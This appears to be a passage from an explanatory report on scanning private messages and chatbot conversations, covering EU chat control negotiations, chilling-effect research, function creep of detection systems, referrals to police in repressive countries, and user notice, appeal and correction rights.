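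In early December, a leaked document suggested that Ireland, which holds the presidency, wanted to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Germany's bar association warned that this could lead to scanning on devices (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December they still disagreed on important points. If they fail, the temporary exemption will continue until 2028.

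Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, makes the strongest practical argument for scanning. It says four out of five criminal investigations began with reports from platforms' voluntary searches (EPP Group, *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*). Targeted orders can't replace all of those reports, because a judge can only authorise a search targeting someone the police already suspect.

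The EPP's claim that the gap in the rules prevented "as many as 55,000 reports" a day is much less convincing. That would be about 20 million a year, roughly what NCMEC received from the whole world in 2024. Germany was still getting more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, during the gap, compared with about 560 in 2024. Some companies may have kept scanning, and many reports may have come from public posts or stored files, which the exemption doesn't concern.

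The bar association's president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. That seems right when a law exists mainly to permit the scanning. But *Podchasov* involved compulsory storage and direct access for a security service, so it doesn't settle whether narrow, voluntary matching of known images is proportionate. Better figures may help answer that question. Alexandersson notes that from 1 February 2027, companies that use the exemption must publish their numbers of matches, error rates and false positives.

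### Do people say less when someone is watching?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or reading because they think someone may be watching. It is hard to measure, since researchers have to count things people didn't do.

The best-known attempt is a 2016 study by Jonathon Penney, who later co-wrote the 2018 article on human-rights-by-design. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, using a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. Using data from January 2012 to August 2014, he compared the articles' monthly views before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about US surveillance.

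Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it. In a simple version, the number of views in month $t$ is

$$V_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 A_t\,(t - t_0) + e_t$$

where $t_0$ is June 2013, $A_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards, and $e_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump and $\beta_3$ a change in the trend. Penney found a sudden drop and a change from a rising trend to a falling one. Views had reached about 3.0 million a month just before the news and fell to about 2.2 million within two months, a drop of more than a quarter.

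This result calls for caution. The articles had also had months with about 2.2 million views before June 2013, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. The Boston Marathon bombing that April probably led many people to read articles about terrorism. Views of the article on Hamas rose and fell so sharply with the news from Gaza that Penney also ran the analysis without it. The view counts available at the time also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which a growing number of people used. However, Penney found no similar drop in articles on less sensitive security topics, which makes a general decline in traffic a less likely explanation.

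Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but much smaller effect in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Together, the two studies make it quite likely that some people held back but don't establish how many.

There is less evidence on chatbots. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 people talked about themselves to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person was. Human review makes a vendor's alerts more accurate, but this result suggests it may also make users less open. In 2024 Zhiping Zhang and colleagues published interviews with 19 chatbot users. Some left out or changed personal details, while others saw losing privacy as necessary to get a useful answer. The sample is too small to estimate how common either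 response is, and the study wasn't about police referrals.

A vendor could repeat Penney's Wikipedia study with chatbots. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its quarterly number of police referrals on 30 October 2026. It could compare how many conversations concerned suicidal thoughts, abuse at home or violent fantasies before and after that date, using conversations about cooking and homework as controls. A system like Clio would let it do this without anyone reading the conversations. Some of the missing conversations might have been about real attacks, so a fall wouldn't be entirely bad, but a large fall in questions about abuse at home would be a serious harm.

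### Will a detector keep its original purpose?

In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that blocks web pages containing child abuse images. In 2011 a court ordered BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site for pirated films. The court could make that order partly because the system already existed. Abelson and colleagues predicted that scanning on devices would expand to other uses in a similar way, and noted that the EU's interest had already spread from child abuse to terrorism and organised crime.

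A hash list is easy to misuse because a hash doesn't reveal what the original picture shows. A company that receives a new list can't tell whether a government has added a banned pamphlet. Apple's answer was to require that each hash come from two organisations under different governments, and then to have a person review matches, which would expose the pamphlet. These safeguards would stop one government from secretly adding a picture, but they wouldn't stop an open order backed by law.

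A reasoning model is much easier to redirect than a list, because staff only need to edit its written policy. A government could have "insults to the president" added to that policy in an afternoon. A vendor should therefore log every change to its detection policy, show the log to an outside auditor, and publish the categories it looks for.

Defenders of scanning reply that a new purpose can be a good one. Companies now use hashes to find terrorist videos as well as abuse images, and few people would want them to stop. This reply is fair when a legislature or court decides in public and people can challenge the decision. It doesn't justify secret changes, because users can't foresee a rule they have never seen, so the law would fail the first part of the human rights test.

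### When the authority is the abuser

In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government censorship order to a website abroad. He received a ten-year prison sentence. Yahoo was answering a demand, but some vendors would report users to the authorities without being asked. If such a vendor followed the same procedure in every country, it could send dissidents' conversations to the governments they fear.

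The simplest precaution is to make no referrals to the police in repressive countries, but that would also withhold help from victims of stalkers and violent husbands. A government that endangers journalists may still arrest people for ordinary violent crimes, so a referral could help protect a woman whose former partner is planning to kill her.

A vendor could instead report to the police only threats of serious violence against an identifiable person, and only when the conduct would also be a crime in a country with independent courts. Extradition treaties commonly contain a similar condition. A reviewer who knows the country would remove political opinions, religion and sexuality from the alert. Even then, the police would learn the user's name and could search his phone for what was removed, so the vendor would sometimes have to choose between protecting the user and protecting the person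 threatened. If the user is a known opposition figure or the evidence is weak, the vendor should probably offer help through the product and not contact the police.

Sending alerts through the FBI, as OpenAI did with the Brazilian farmer, adds another check by people who may know the foreign police force. It also gives the US government information about foreigners.

A vendor that refuses to volunteer information can still be pressured to hand over what it stores. A government can threaten local employees or block the service until it gets the data, as Russia tried to do with Telegram. Deleting unflagged conversations quickly protects users better than promising to resist. Vendors also need to be careful how they label flagged conversations, because a security service that calls any opposition "extremism" could use a file with that label against the user.

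### Notice, appeal and correction

People can't challenge a report they don't know about. In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated its earlier finding that Russian remedies were ineffective partly because the authorities never told people they had been under surveillance. But immediate notice could tip off someone who is planning an attack. The vendor could notify the user after 90 days, unless a judge agrees that the police need longer. Where notice might endanger a victim, the police should have a chance to warn her first.

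The notice should include the date of the referral, the recipient, the rule involved, and the passages the company sent. An innocent person cannot rebut a general statement that they "violated our policies." Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. Article 18, which covers reports to the police, does not require them to tell the user.

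An appeal works only if someone who didn't make the original decision hears it and the user can add evidence. The San Francisco father could have sent Google the nurse's message asking for the photographs. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide a free complaints process that doesn't rely only on automation. But it defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside that rule. A vendor can offer the same process anyway, with a final appeal to someone outside the company.

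A correction has to reach everyone who received the report. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell each recipient it disclosed the data to. A report may pass from the vendor to NCMEC or the FBI, then to a national police force and a local station, and each may keep a copy. The Irish police kept data on people they had already cleared. The vendor should therefore give each referral a reference number, send any correction to the first recipient, and ask that recipient to pass it on. Police should tell the vendor when they clear someone, so that it can restore the account and delete the flag.

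None of this gives back the 54 days that the Brazilian farmer spent in custody without charge. A vendor could set aside money to compensate people who lose a job, a home or their liberty because of a careless referral, without making them sue. It would then share the losses from its false positives, which now fall almost entirely on the people it reports. The fund should pay only when the company failed to follow its own procedure, because having to pay for every honest mistake might lead the company to stop reporting real threats.
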